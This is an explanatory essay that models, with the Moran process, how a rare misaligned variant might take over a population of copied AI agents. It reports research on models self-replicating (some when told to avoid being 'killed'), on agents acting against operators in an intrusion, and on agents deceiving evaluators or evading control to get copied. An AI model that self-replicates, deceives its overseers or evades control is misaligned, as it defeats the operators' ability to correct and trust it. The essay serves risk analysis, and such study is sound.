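# Whether a rare misaligned variant takes over a population of copied AI agents: calculating with the Moran process

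## The question and the Moran process

The Moran process is a model of a fixed-size population. At each step, one individual reproduces and its offspring replaces an individual that dies. Population geneticists use the model to calculate the probability that a new genetic variant, starting with a single carrier, will eventually replace all others. The same arithmetic applies to any population whose members leave copies and disappear, which can include AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks with little supervision).

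Suppose a company runs 100 copies of one agent, all with the same model, instructions and stored notes. Every so often, the company shuts one copy down and replaces it with a duplicate of an agent that is still running, notes included. It tends to duplicate agents that have been doing well. Now one of the 100 acquires an aim that nobody at the company intended, perhaps through a bad edit to its notes. Every duplicate of that agent inherits the aim, which also changes how often the company picks the agent for duplication. The agent is now a misaligned variant, meaning a heritable version with aims its operators or users did not intend. The other 99 are the residents. How likely are the descendants of that one agent to eventually make up all 100?

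Chassang (2026, *Interactive Alignment*) gives a reason to think such an aim could help an agent spread. In Chassang's model, farming agents trade with one another to make beer, and each agent then divides its beer between humans and the expansion of its own farm. An agent's chance of taking over a vacant farm is proportional to what it invests in expansion, so whatever it sends to humans lowers its chance of leaving a copy. The case remains hypothetical. Chassang discusses the Hugging Face attack, in which AI agents departed from their instructions, and notes that official reports do not suggest the agents copied themselves. In the 100-agent case, though, the company copies the agents, so they don't have to copy themselves.

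### One step of the process

Each step consists of two random draws. The copying draw picks an agent to duplicate, and an agent's chance in this draw is proportional to its fitness. Fitness is only a weight: an agent with fitness 2 is twice as likely to come up as an agent with fitness 1. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, suggest picturing a roulette wheel on which each individual has a field as large as its fitness. The removal draw picks an agent to delete, and here every agent has the same chance. The new copy then takes the deleted agent's place. Both draws can land on the same agent, as Nowak (2006), in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, points out, in which case its own copy replaces it and nothing changes. (All this assumes that any agent can replace any other, and that replacements happen one at a time.)

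Four agents are enough to see it work. Let one be a misaligned variant with fitness 2 and the other three be residents with fitness 1, so that the wheel has a total size of 5. The variant wins the copying draw with probability 2/5, and the removal draw hits a resident with probability 3/4. Both happen together, giving two variants, with probability 2/5 × 3/4 = 0.30. For the variant to die out at once, a resident has to win the copying draw (3/5) and the variant has to come up for removal (1/4), which has probability 0.15. In the remaining 55% of cases the numbers stay as they were. The same multiplication gives the other rows:

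| Variants among the four agents | Chance of one more | Chance of one fewer | Chance of no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.68 |

In one possible run, the variant is chosen for copying in step 1 and its copy replaces a resident, leaving two of each. In step 2 a resident's copy replaces another resident. In step 3 a resident's copy replaces one of the variants, and in step 4 another resident's copy replaces the last one. The variant dies out in four steps even though it has twice the fitness of the residents.

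### Why one type ends up alone

In the four-agent example, the population can no longer change once it has zero variants or four, because only one type is left to copy. Any mixed population has at least a 9.6% chance of reaching one of these two states within the next two steps. If it is still mixed after that, it has at least the same chance over the following two steps. The probability that both types are still present is therefore below 1 in 20,000 after 200 steps, and it keeps falling towards zero.

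Larger populations take longer, but the argument is the same. In *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies*, Souza, Ferreira and Neves (2018) explain that one type is certain to take over eventually because the population is finite and there is no mutation, meaning that each copy has the same type as the agent it came from. The process ends in fixation, when only one type remains. A type's fixation probability is its chance of being the one that remains, usually starting from a single copy.

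If we wait long enough, all N agents will descend from one of the agents running today. When no agent has a fitness advantage, each is equally likely to be that ancestor, so each has a 1/N chance. A type that starts with i copies therefore has a fixation probability of i/N. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, use 1/N as the neutral benchmark and define selection as favouring a takeover when the fixation probability exceeds it.

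So an unintended aim with no effect on copying still has a 1% chance of taking over the company's 100 agents, and would have a 10% chance in a group of ten.

### A variant with a constant advantage or handicap

Now suppose a variant's fitness is r times a resident's, however many variants there are. Then, at every count, the chance of losing a variant is 1/r times the chance of gaining one. In the table above, r = 2, so each "one fewer" figure is half the "one more" figure, up to rounding.

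This fixed ratio is what makes the problem easy. The takeover chance at any count is an average of the takeover chances one count up and one count down, weighted by how likely each move is. Since the upward move is r times as likely, the average only balances if the next copy adds 1/r as much to the takeover chance as the previous copy did. With four agents and r = 2, the first copy is worth 8/15, the second adds 4/15, the third 2/15 and the fourth 1/15, which brings the total to 1. The single variant in the example therefore had a 53% chance of taking over, against a neutral benchmark of 25%. Summing the same kind of series for any N and r gives the fixation probability ρ of a single variant:

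$$\rho = \frac{1 - 1/r}{1 - r^{-N}}$$

(At r = 1 the expression becomes 0/0, but as r approaches 1 it approaches 1/N, as it should.)

For the company's 100 agents, take a variant with a 10% advantage, r = 1.1. The numerator is 1 − 0.9091 = 0.0909. The denominator is almost exactly 1, because 1.1 to the power 100 is about 13,800 and its inverse is tiny. The fixation probability is about 0.091. For a variant with a 10% handicap, r = 0.9, the numerator is −0.111 and the denominator about −37,648, which gives roughly 0.000003, or three in a million. Nowak works out these and several other values for N = 100. The same formula gives the column for a population of ten:

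| Relative fitness r | Fixation probability, N = 10 | Fixation probability, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.000003 |
| 0.99 | 0.096 | 0.0058 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 1.01 | 0.105 | 0.016 |
| 1.1 | 0.148 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The effect of a handicap depends heavily on the size of the population. Among 100 agents, a 10% handicap makes takeover more than 3,000 times less likely than it would be with no handicap. Among ten agents, the same handicap only lowers the chance of takeover from 10% to about 6%. If misaligned agents perform slightly worse and so leave fewer copies, that gives an operator very little protection in a small group.

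An advantage also does not guarantee takeover. Starting from one copy, a variant with r = 1.1 disappears from the 100-agent population about 91% of the time, mostly while it is still so rare that a couple of unlucky removals can eliminate it. For a variant that already has i copies, the numerator of the formula becomes 1 − r^(−i). The takeover chance is about 61% with ten copies and about 85% with twenty, so luck alone is unlikely to stop the variant once it makes up a fifth of the population.

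### Fitness that depends on who else is there

A constant r works when an aim's effect on copying does not depend on the other agents, but not when agents deal with one another. In Chassang's model, each agent can see its partner's principles before deciding whether to trade. A selfish agent that sends nothing to humans expands quickly among partners who trade with anyone. Among partners who refuse to trade with selfish agents, it makes no beer and cannot expand. If selfish agents become common, they can trade with each other, so the refusals hurt them less. An agent's payoff, which is what it gains from one interaction, depends on its partner's type. Its fitness is therefore frequency-dependent, meaning that it depends on how many agents of each type there are.

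The two draws work as before, but the fields on the roulette wheel change size whenever the mix of agents changes, so r has a separate value for every possible number of variants. A variant may do badly as a single copy and well at thirty copies, or the reverse, and its fixation probability depends on all these values of r. An exact formula for this probability still exists when there are two types.

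The older way of studying frequency-dependent fitness is the replicator equation, which McAvoy and Hauert (2015), in *Structural Symmetry in Evolutionary Games*, credit to Taylor and Jonker in 1978. It describes an infinitely large population by the share of each type. Each share grows or shrinks at a proportional rate equal to the type's fitness minus the population's average fitness. The equation has no randomness, so the same starting shares always lead to the same future. A variant with r = 1.1 is certain to take over, a variant with r = 0.9 is certain to vanish, and neutral types keep their shares forever.

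The Moran process and the replicator equation are closely related. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005) showed in *Coevolutionary Dynamics* that the random part of the Moran process shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the population grows. This leaves a version of the replicator equation with the same resting points, though it moves towards them at a different speed. The replicator equation is therefore a good guide for a type that already holds a sizeable share of a large population. It is a poor guide to the fate of a single copy, however large the population. As N grows, the fixation probability of a single advantageous copy approaches 1 − 1/r, which is only 9% for r = 1.1, so the copy is about as likely to be lost from a million agents as from a hundred.

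Frequency dependence can widen the disagreement. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues studied players who meet repeatedly and can cooperate or defect each time. A lone player of tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then repeats the partner's last move, earns less than the constant defectors around it. It would earn more than they do if its type exceeded a certain share of the population, called the invasion barrier. Under the replicator equation, a type below the barrier always dies out. In a finite population, a lucky run of draws can carry it across, and Nowak and colleagues found fixation probabilities above 1/N for a range of intermediate population sizes. The newcomer in their example is cooperative, but the same mathematics would apply to misaligned agents that do well only when they interact with one another.

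When each type does better while rare, the replicator equation predicts a stable mixture, but the Moran process must still end in fixation. Traulsen and Hauert note that the average time to fixation in such cases grows exponentially with population size. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026), which applies the Moran process to a simulated queueing system, followed ten populations of 10,000 individuals for 50,000 steps each. All of them hovered around the mixture that the replicator equation predicts, and none reached fixation. These runs were fairly short, with only five removals per individual. Even without selection, an evenly split population of that size would need about 69 million steps on average to reach fixation. The simulation supports the replicator equation as a short-term approximation, but gives little information about how long such mixtures last.

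### Where the model comes from

In 1930, R. A. Fisher published approximations of a new variant's chance of survival in populations where a whole generation replaces the previous one at once (recounted in Moran 1960, *The survival of a mutant gene under selection. II*). In 1958, the Australian geneticist P. A. P. Moran modified a model of that kind, due to Sewall Wright, so that births and deaths happened one at a time. The number of variants can then change by at most one per step, which makes exact answers possible. Moran considered selection in a second paper the same year, with fitness fixed by an individual's type.

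Researchers combined the Moran process with games much later. Taylor and colleagues mention simulations published between 1997 and 2000 that used an equivalent process. The researchers who ran them disagreed about how far finite populations depart from the replicator equation. The analytic treatment dates from 2004, when Martin Nowak, Akira Sasaki, Christine Taylor and Drew Fudenberg published the two papers discussed above, on tit-for-tat and on the general two-type game. The exact formula doesn't work with three or more types, so in *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process with three or more strategies*, Ferreira and Neves (2018) obtain the probabilities from a large system of linear equations.

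Researchers have since run the process on language-model agents. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated game. Each agent's total payoff determined its chance of being copied. In one illustrative run, a population of eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents became entirely aggressive after 29 steps. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeats the experiment with newer models, also with populations of twelve.

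## Choosing the individuals, the variants and the replacement rule

The company with 100 agents duplicated whole agents, including their notes, and replaced them one at a time. Real deployments can differ in each of these ways, so before calculating, a modeller has to decide what the N individuals are, what can make them differ, and how one replaces another.

### What counts as one individual

Training a language model produces a large file of numbers, called its weights, and thousands of programs can run from the same file at once. A modeller could take the individuals to be the running programs, the agents that have their own notes and instructions, or the versions of the model.

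A running instance is a single process working on a task. It is born when someone launches it and dies when the task ends. N can be very large. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites OpenAI's report of running roughly 10,000 agents at once in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. But instances often leave no descendants. If the operator starts every new instance from the same template, anything an old instance picked up, including an unintended aim, disappears with it. A variant can't spread by copying in such a population, however large N is.

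An agent with its own instructions and notes can outlast many instances, because the operator can stop it and later restart it from the same notes. A copy of the agent inherits its weights, instructions and notes. Birth means copying this bundle and death means deleting it. N is the number of bundles in use, which might be ten in a small firm and thousands in a large one. The inherited part can be short. In the farming economy that Chassang simulates, it is a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary English that goes into the prompt for each of the agent's decisions.

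If the individual is a model version, birth is the release of a version derived from an earlier one, and death is its retirement. N is then small, perhaps a handful of versions at one company. A new version is rarely an exact copy of its parent, so the assumption of no mutation fails at almost every birth.

Whether the individuals are agents or model versions has a large effect on the answer. A neutral variant has a one in 10,000 chance of taking over 10,000 agents, but a one in five chance of taking over five model versions. A 1% fitness advantage raises the chance about a hundredfold for the agents, to 1%, but only from 20% to 20.4% for the model versions.

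N should include only agents that can replace one another, so it would be a mistake to use the largest headcount available. OpenAI's 10,000 agents show how many can run together, but they would form a Moran population only if new agents were copies of existing agents and replaced existing ones.

Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that a testing lab saw agents change their underlying model without being told to. If such an agent keeps its notes, its aims may survive the switch. A type could then take over the population of agents while several model versions remain in use. For unintended aims, the best unit to count is usually the agent with its own memory and instructions, because two agents with the same weights can have different notes.

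### Three conditions for selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, new individuals resemble the ones they come from, and some variants propagate faster than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all three. Whether deployed agents meet these conditions depends a good deal on how the operator runs them.

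Ten thousand agents with identical weights and instructions, and no memories of their own, are all one type. They may still behave differently, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, but a copy doesn't inherit those random choices. Heritable differences have to come from fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), edited instructions or accumulated memory. A misaligned variant can arise this way without anyone intending it. Chassang's agents revise their constitutions after each round based on their results, and repeated revisions for performance can weaken the principles about humans or merge them with goals of growth. Hendrycks expects customers to add variation too, with some companies instructing agents not to break the law and less responsible ones telling them only "don't get caught breaking the law."

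Inheritance can be more faithful than in biology because a computer can copy a file exactly, but it depends on which files the operator copies. If the duplicate gets the weights but starts with empty notes, it inherits an aim that arose through fine-tuning but not one stored in the notes. Hendrycks argues that retention doesn't require reproduction, only that later systems resemble earlier ones, for instance because they imitate them. This follows from the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes over time. It is a fair standard for whether selection occurs, but the Moran process also requires each new agent to have one identifiable parent and share its type.

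The third condition holds if an agent's type affects its chance of being copied. Hendrycks's examples of traits that could help an agent get copied include being useful to the user and merely appearing useful. A takeover requires a variant to exist and its copies to inherit the difference, but it doesn't require this third condition, because a neutral variant still has a 1/N chance of taking over.

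### How one agent comes to replace another

Agents might pay for their own copies from their earnings, as Chassang's farming agents do when they invest in expansion. This follows the Moran rule if one farm dies at a time, at random, and we ignore the split between barley and hops growers. Of the ways agents might be copied, this one fits the rule most closely.

More often today, an operator chooses which agents to copy. Lo and Zhao note that humans still have considerable influence over which systems get deployed, funded and replicated. The more strictly the operator goes by results, the less well the Moran rule fits. Suppose the operator always copies the top scorer, and a single variant reliably scores 10% above everyone else. The variant is copied every time, so its numbers can never fall and it is certain to take over. The Moran process with r = 1.1 gives it a 9% chance. If the variant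 scored 10% below everyone else, the operator would never copy it. The Moran rule suits an operator whose choices are noisier, for example because scores vary from task to task and a better agent comes out on top only somewhat more often. It doesn't suit an operator who updates the whole fleet at once.

Users can also influence which variants are copied by switching products. In Hendrycks's example, people abandoned the web browser Internet Explorer, Microsoft issued its final version in 2022, and Microsoft's newer browser uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. User demand can affect removal as well as copying, since companies shut down products that nobody uses. Suppose a variant has 1.1 times a resident's weight in the copying draw and 1/1.1 times its weight in the removal draw. Because the advantage applies in both draws, r rises from 1.1 to 1.21, and the variant's chance of taking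 over a population of 100 agents rises from 9% to 17%. A market also tends to grow or shrink, whereas the Moran process keeps N fixed.

### Whether agents can copy themselves

In all of these cases a human may still do the copying, or at least be able to stop it. That would change if agents could reproduce without help. The 2026 report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* counts an agent as self-replicating only if it sets up a complete, working replica of itself, including its weights, on other machines without human supervision.

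In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on the skills needed for self-replication. They concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but that they succeeded on many of the component skills and were improving rapidly. Later results are stronger. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that Xudong Pan of Fudan University and colleagues found that 11 of 32 models copied themselves when prompts told them to avoid being "killed". In May 2026, the research group Palisade published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, in which one openly available model completed the whole sequence of hacking and self-replication in up to 19% of attempts. Palisade's summary reports that the best closed model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, succeeded in 81% of attempts, and that a successful replica can go on to make further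 copies.

The choice of individual affects how to interpret the 81% figure. Opus 4.6 set up an open model's weights on the new machine, rather than its own, together with a copy of its instructions and supporting software. The new agent counts as Opus's offspring if an individual is an agent defined by its instructions, even though the two run on different models, but not if an individual is a model version.

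The most recent tests of self-replication concern cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report that small models can complete many of the steps, and that stronger models can complete the whole process in simplified tests. They expect small models to reach that level by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its historical rate. A population of such replicators might double every few days, whereas the Moran process assumes a fixed population size N. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the tests left out some security steps. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes the researchers' caveat that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

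*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is more sceptical. It rates the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it examined point in opposite directions. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about what newer ones can do. Uuk and colleagues also caution that success in an artificial test may not carry over to real conditions, and that concern still applies.

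There is much less evidence of agents copying themselves outside tests. Lo and Zhao report that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in an OpenAI capability evaluation took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. These agents acted against their operator's intentions, but Chassang thinks the accounts fit agents persuading one another better than agents multiplying. So agents can copy themselves under favourable test conditions, but in ordinary deployments the operator still mostly decides which agent is copied.

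### Natural selection or breeding?

Hendrycks argues that selection will favour selfish AI systems, where "selfish" describes behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense and implies no conscious intent. Competition pushes companies to hand over more decisions to AI and to drop checks that slow them down. An agent with weaker constraints has more options, so it will generally do better, and rivals then copy whatever succeeds. On this view, a careful developer can't solve the problem alone, because other developers' less restrained agents will outcompete its own.

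In terms of the Moran process, Hendrycks claims that r is above 1 for many misaligned variants. He gives reasons for this but doesn't estimate the value of r, which we need to calculate the chance of a takeover.

In an April 2026 paper, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels call AI "evolvable" if its components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In the abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

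The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already objected to Hendrycks that AI development looks much more like breeding. People don't usually breed dogs that attack people, and dogs became docile as a result. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, published by Human Progress, Boudry's test for domestication is whether humans control reproduction. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he says current AI development passes this test even when developers use repeated rounds of variation and selection, because humans define the benchmarks and decide what gets copied. But *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich's 2024 paper, accepts that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

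Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding can go wrong too, because breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their behaviour and may never see a rare but catastrophic failure. They also cite the self-copying results as opening a path to the ecosystem scenario, but concede that these are "not yet a consequence of evolution". Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that judging by behaviour carries some risk, but points out that dog breeders did the same for millennia without knowing any genetics.

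How much protection breeding gives depends on what the breeder can detect, and the Moran process gives a rough estimate. Suppose a variant would have a 10% advantage, but the operator recognises and rejects it in a fraction d of the copying draws it would win, then draws again. Its relative fitness r becomes 1.1 × (1 − d). Rejecting it one time in eleven cancels the advantage. Rejecting it one time in five lowers r to 0.88, and the chance that it takes over 100 agents falls below one in a million. Even mediocre screening would therefore work very well, as long as the variant's behaviour sometimes reveals its aim. If the aim shows only in situations that the operator never tests, d is zero and the chance of takeover is still 9%.

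Boudry's further claim that a deployed model gains nothing by deceiving people, because its propagation doesn't depend on it, holds for instances that all start from one template but not for the company that duplicates its most successful agents. There, an agent that misleads its evaluators into a better score gets copied more often. In Lo and Zhao's model, weak penalties fail to discourage self-directed behaviour, while very strong ones can favour agents that only appear compliant or that evade control. Screening can then make d smaller over time, because the variants that remain are the ones it misses.

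The two scenarios are therefore ends of a scale, and a deployment can move along it without anyone deciding to move it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for measurable thresholds for when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls. The fixation calculation works anywhere on the scale where the replacement rule roughly holds, but breeding changes the fitness values that go into it.

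### From the model to a deployed system

The table uses an agent with its own memory and instructions as the individual.

| Element of the model | Counterpart in a deployed system | Where the match can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | An agent with its weights, instructions and notes | The agent switches to another model |
| Population size N | Agents that can take one another's places | The number of agents grows or shrinks |
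| Type | A heritable difference in weights, instructions or notes | The operator wipes the notes when copying |
| Copying draw | Duplicating a running agent | New agents all come from one template |
| Removal draw | Shutting an agent down, regardless of its type | The operator removes poor performers first |
| Fitness | Whatever raises an agent's chance of being duplicated | The operator always copies the top scorer |
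| Mutation | A heritable change from fine-tuning, an edit or new memories | Changes occur at almost every copying |
| Fixation | Every agent descends from one type | Agents adopt the aim without being copied |

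## Measuring payoffs and converting them into fitness

The Moran process requires a fitness for each type in every possible mix of types. When agents interact, a modeller first builds a table of the payoffs from one interaction for every pairing of types, then uses a formula to convert average payoffs into chances of being copied. The table can be based on assumptions about how agents behave or on payoffs recorded while agents interact.

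### Deriving payoffs from assumptions

In Chassang's farming model, barley growers trade with hops growers. With harvests fixed at one unit, each partner gets one unit of beer from a trade and sends a share s of it to humans. The sharing game is a simplified version with only one kind of farm, so that any agent can trade with any other. It has three types. An enforcer (E) shares with humans and refuses to trade with selfish agents. An unconditional sharer (U) shares and trades with everyone. A selfish agent (S), the misaligned variant, shares nothing and trades with anyone who is willing. The payoff is whatever the agent has left for expansion:

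| Payoff to | against E | against U | against S |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 − s | 1 − s | 0 |
| U | 1 − s | 1 − s | 1 − s |
| S | 0 | 1 | 1 |

(Chassang calls U an "altruist" and E an "altruistic enforcer". A stricter type in the same model, the norm enforcer, refuses to trade with U as well.)

An agent's average payoff weights each entry by how common that partner is. If enforcers make up a share x_E of the population and selfish agents a share x_S, the averages are:

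$$\pi_E = (1-s)(1-x_S), \qquad \pi_U = 1-s, \qquad \pi_S = 1-x_E$$

U always earns at least as much as E, and more whenever there are selfish agents to trade with. S earns more than U whenever the enforcers' share of the population is below s.

Suppose s = 0.5 and the population has 60 E, 30 U and 10 S. The average payoffs are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.40. If fitness equals payoff, the next copy is selfish with probability 4/46, or 8.7%, which is below the selfish agents' 10% share of the population. The next copy is an enforcer with probability 58.7%, which is also below the enforcers' 60% share, so only the unconditional sharers are gaining. Once their growth has reduced the enforcers to fewer than 50, selfish agents earn more than unconditional sharers. An enforcer that stops refusing trades is not penalized, because nobody refuses to trade with U. Chassang proves that any population whose enforcement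 rules stop at some finite level can unravel in this way.

The shares in these formulas include the agent itself, as they do in Chassang's calculations. A single selfish agent among 99 enforcers therefore has an average payoff of 1/100, as if it could sometimes trade with itself. This makes more sense in the version with two crops, where a selfish barley grower can meet a selfish hops grower if both groups have the same mix of types. If we left the agent out of its own shares, the lone selfish agent would earn zero, and with fitness equal to payoff it could never be copied. With the agent included, it earns about 2% of an enforcer's 0.495, so a takeover is very unlikely but possible.

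The zeros in the table are correct only if enforcers recognise a selfish agent every time. Chassang concedes that it may be hard to check whether an agent applies its constitution to every decision. Suppose enforcers mistake a selfish agent for a sharer in a fraction q of their meetings. In a large population of enforcers, a lone selfish agent then earns about q per meeting, while the enforcers earn 1 − s from one another. The selfish agent is at a disadvantage only if q is below 1 − s, so enforcers have to recognise more than a fraction s of the selfish agents they meet, and this threshold rises as they give more to humans.

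### Measuring payoffs by letting agents play

Willis and colleagues measured payoffs using a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets 0. Earlier research had found that language models are poor at choosing individual moves in such games, so Willis and colleagues had the models write complete strategies in English. ChatGPT-4o turned these strategies into short programs.

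For each model and prompt style, they collected 25 strategies for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. All 75 strategies played one another in matches of 1,000 rounds, and they ran the tournament 20 times. The payoff table contains the average points per round for each pair of attitudes.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and raised the number of Moran runs per condition from 100 to 500. The results offer a useful contrast between Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the "Refine" prompt, which makes the model criticise and rewrite its first strategy, and GPT-5.4 Mini with the plain "Default" prompt. The published tables have no row for neutral agents.

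| Points per round for | against aggressive | against cooperative | against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Refine), aggressive | 2.43 | 2.82 | 2.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Refine), cooperative | 2.77 | 3.00 | 2.92 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (Default), aggressive | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (Default), cooperative | 1.07 | 3.00 | 2.90 |

When an aggressive Claude agent meets a cooperative one, it scores slightly more, 2.82 points to 2.77. This doesn't help it spread, because fitness depends on an agent's total over all its partners, and a cooperative agent in its place would have scored 3.00. In both models, cooperative agents score more than aggressive ones against every kind of partner. Averaged over the three kinds of partner, aggressive agents score 91% as much as cooperative ones with Claude, but only 45% as much with GPT-5.4 Mini.

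In the Moran runs, each of the 12 agents played all the others, so the shares here exclude the agent itself. Runs started with either four aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral agents, or eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral ones. Without selection, aggressive agents would take over in 33% of runs from the first starting mix and 67% from the second. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with all agents aggressive, all cooperative or all neutral. In the runs with noise, each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite.

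| Start and noise | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Refine) | GPT-5.4 Mini (Default) |
|---|---|---|
| 4:4:4, no noise | 23 / 39 / 38 | 2 / 53 / 45 |
| 4:4:4, noise | 29 / 41 / 30 | 14 / 47 / 39 |
| 8:2:2, no noise | 59 / 22 / 20 | 22 / 38 / 40 |
| 8:2:2, noise | 62 / 23 / 15 | 52 / 25 / 23 |

The payoffs explain most of this. In the 8:2:2 start, a cooperative GPT-5.4 Mini agent totals 17.4 points per round over its 11 partners, and an aggressive one totals 11.4. The cooperative agents therefore have a 52% fitness advantage, even though they are heavily outnumbered. With Claude, the totals are 31.0 and 28.0, an 11% advantage, and the results stay much closer to the starting shares.

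Noise made aggressive takeovers more common for both models. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression, because it is less clear that a player should retaliate when any defection might be an accident. Their payoffs suggest another reason. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Default prompt, noise cut what two cooperative agents earn together from 2.99 to 2.07 but barely changed what two aggressive agents earn (from 1.56 to 1.51), so cooperative agents lost most of the benefit of meeting one another.

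Noise mostly seems to weaken selection against aggression rather than favour it. Zúñiga Bolívar tested 12 combinations of model and prompt. With noise, populations in nine of them still became all aggressive at a rate below the starting share of aggressive agents, from both starts. In the other three, all with Gemini models, the rate was somewhat above that share. For a single aggressive variant, noise would therefore usually bring the chance of takeover closer to 1/N without raising it far above that.

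### Why these tables don't describe a misaligned variant

The "aggressive" agent is a stand-in that lets researchers test the method before they have a real misaligned variant to measure. It plays aggressively because its prompt tells it to, so it is doing what its operator asked, and the experiments include no humans it could cheat. A real misaligned variant might cooperate well with other agents, and a prisoner's dilemma would then class it as cooperative. The selfish type in the sharing game is similar, since it is a good trading partner but is misaligned because it keeps everything afterwards.

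Each attitude's payoff is also an average over strategies. An agent in these experiments draws a new strategy from its set of 25 for each match, a design Willis and colleagues chose to prevent selection among strategies with the same attitude. A real variant would pass on one particular strategy, which could be much better or worse than the average of the 25. The averages also depend on which strategies the model happened to write. In the first version of Zúñiga Bolívar's study, two of the sets for Gemini 3.1 Pro contained only 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75. Completing them changed the most common winner for one prompt from neutral to cooperative.

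A mixed start is a further problem, because a variant that begins with four or eight copies out of 12 has already survived the stage at which most variants disappear. Its payoffs can also be quite different from those of a single copy. With ChatGPT-4o and the Default prompt, for example, aggressive agents earn 1.81 against each other, more than the 1.55 a cooperative agent earns against them, so they do well when they are common. From the 8:2:2 start, 66% of Willis and colleagues' runs ended all aggressive, almost exactly the starting share. Aggression is neutral at that starting point, where the published payoffs give all three attitudes a total of about 21.4 points per round. But a single aggressive agent among 11 cooperative ones would total 23.0, 27% less than the others' total of about 31.6. To find a lone variant's chances, one has to start from a single copy or calculate them from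 the payoff table.

For a real deployment, it would be better to run the actual variant (the agent with the altered notes, say) alongside the residents on their ordinary work, and record whatever the operator looks at when choosing which agent to copy.

### When agents can read each other's code

The sharing game assumes that agents can tell what type their partner is. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested a similar setting in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before moving. They gave the model Kimi-K2 one of three objectives: maximise its payoff, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or maximise it using deception where that helps. The deceptive objective is closer to misalignment than an aggressive attitude is, although it still comes from a prompt.

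Each pair of agents played ten rounds of program writing and could study the opponent's earlier code before each rewrite. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the average payoffs into the replicator equation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so a few agents of either type could not spread in a population of the other. In the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take coins meant for the other player, plain payoff maximisers displaced both other types from every mixed starting point. The winners differed between the two games even though the model and the three objectives were the same, so a payoff table measured on one task may be a poor guide to another.

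Only the agents with the deceptive objective regularly wrote code intended to mislead, and doing so didn't earn them much more than their opponents earned. The replicator equation can't show how often a single deceptive agent would get past the invasion barrier by luck.

### Selection intensity

The Coin Game also shows why payoffs can't always serve directly as fitness. A player loses two points whenever the opponent takes one of its coins, so its average payoff can be negative, but its chance of being copied can't be. Adding the same amount to every payoff would make them all positive. This doesn't change the results of the replicator equation, but it does change those of the Moran process. For example, payoffs of 1 and 2 give one type twice the other's chance of being copied, but adding 10 to both reduces that advantage to about 9%.

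A more basic problem is that a payoff table doesn't show how much payoffs matter to whoever does the copying. The usual solution, which Nowak and colleagues used in their 2004 work on tit-for-tat, is to give every agent a baseline fitness and add the payoff to it with a weight w between 0 and 1:

$$\text{fitness} = 1 - w + w \times \text{payoff}$$

The weight w is the selection intensity. At w = 0, every agent has fitness 1 and the payoffs have no effect. At w = 1, fitness equals payoff, which Willis and colleagues effectively assumed.

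An alternative is to make fitness an exponential function of payoff:

$$\text{fitness} = e^{\,w \times \text{payoff}}$$

This fitness is always positive, even if payoffs are negative. Adding the same amount to all payoffs multiplies every fitness by the same factor, so only the differences between payoffs matter. Here w can be larger than 1. When w is small, the two formulas nearly agree.

The next table applies both conversions to a single selfish agent in a sharing game with 100 agents and s = 0.5. It gives the selfish agent's fitness divided by a resident's.

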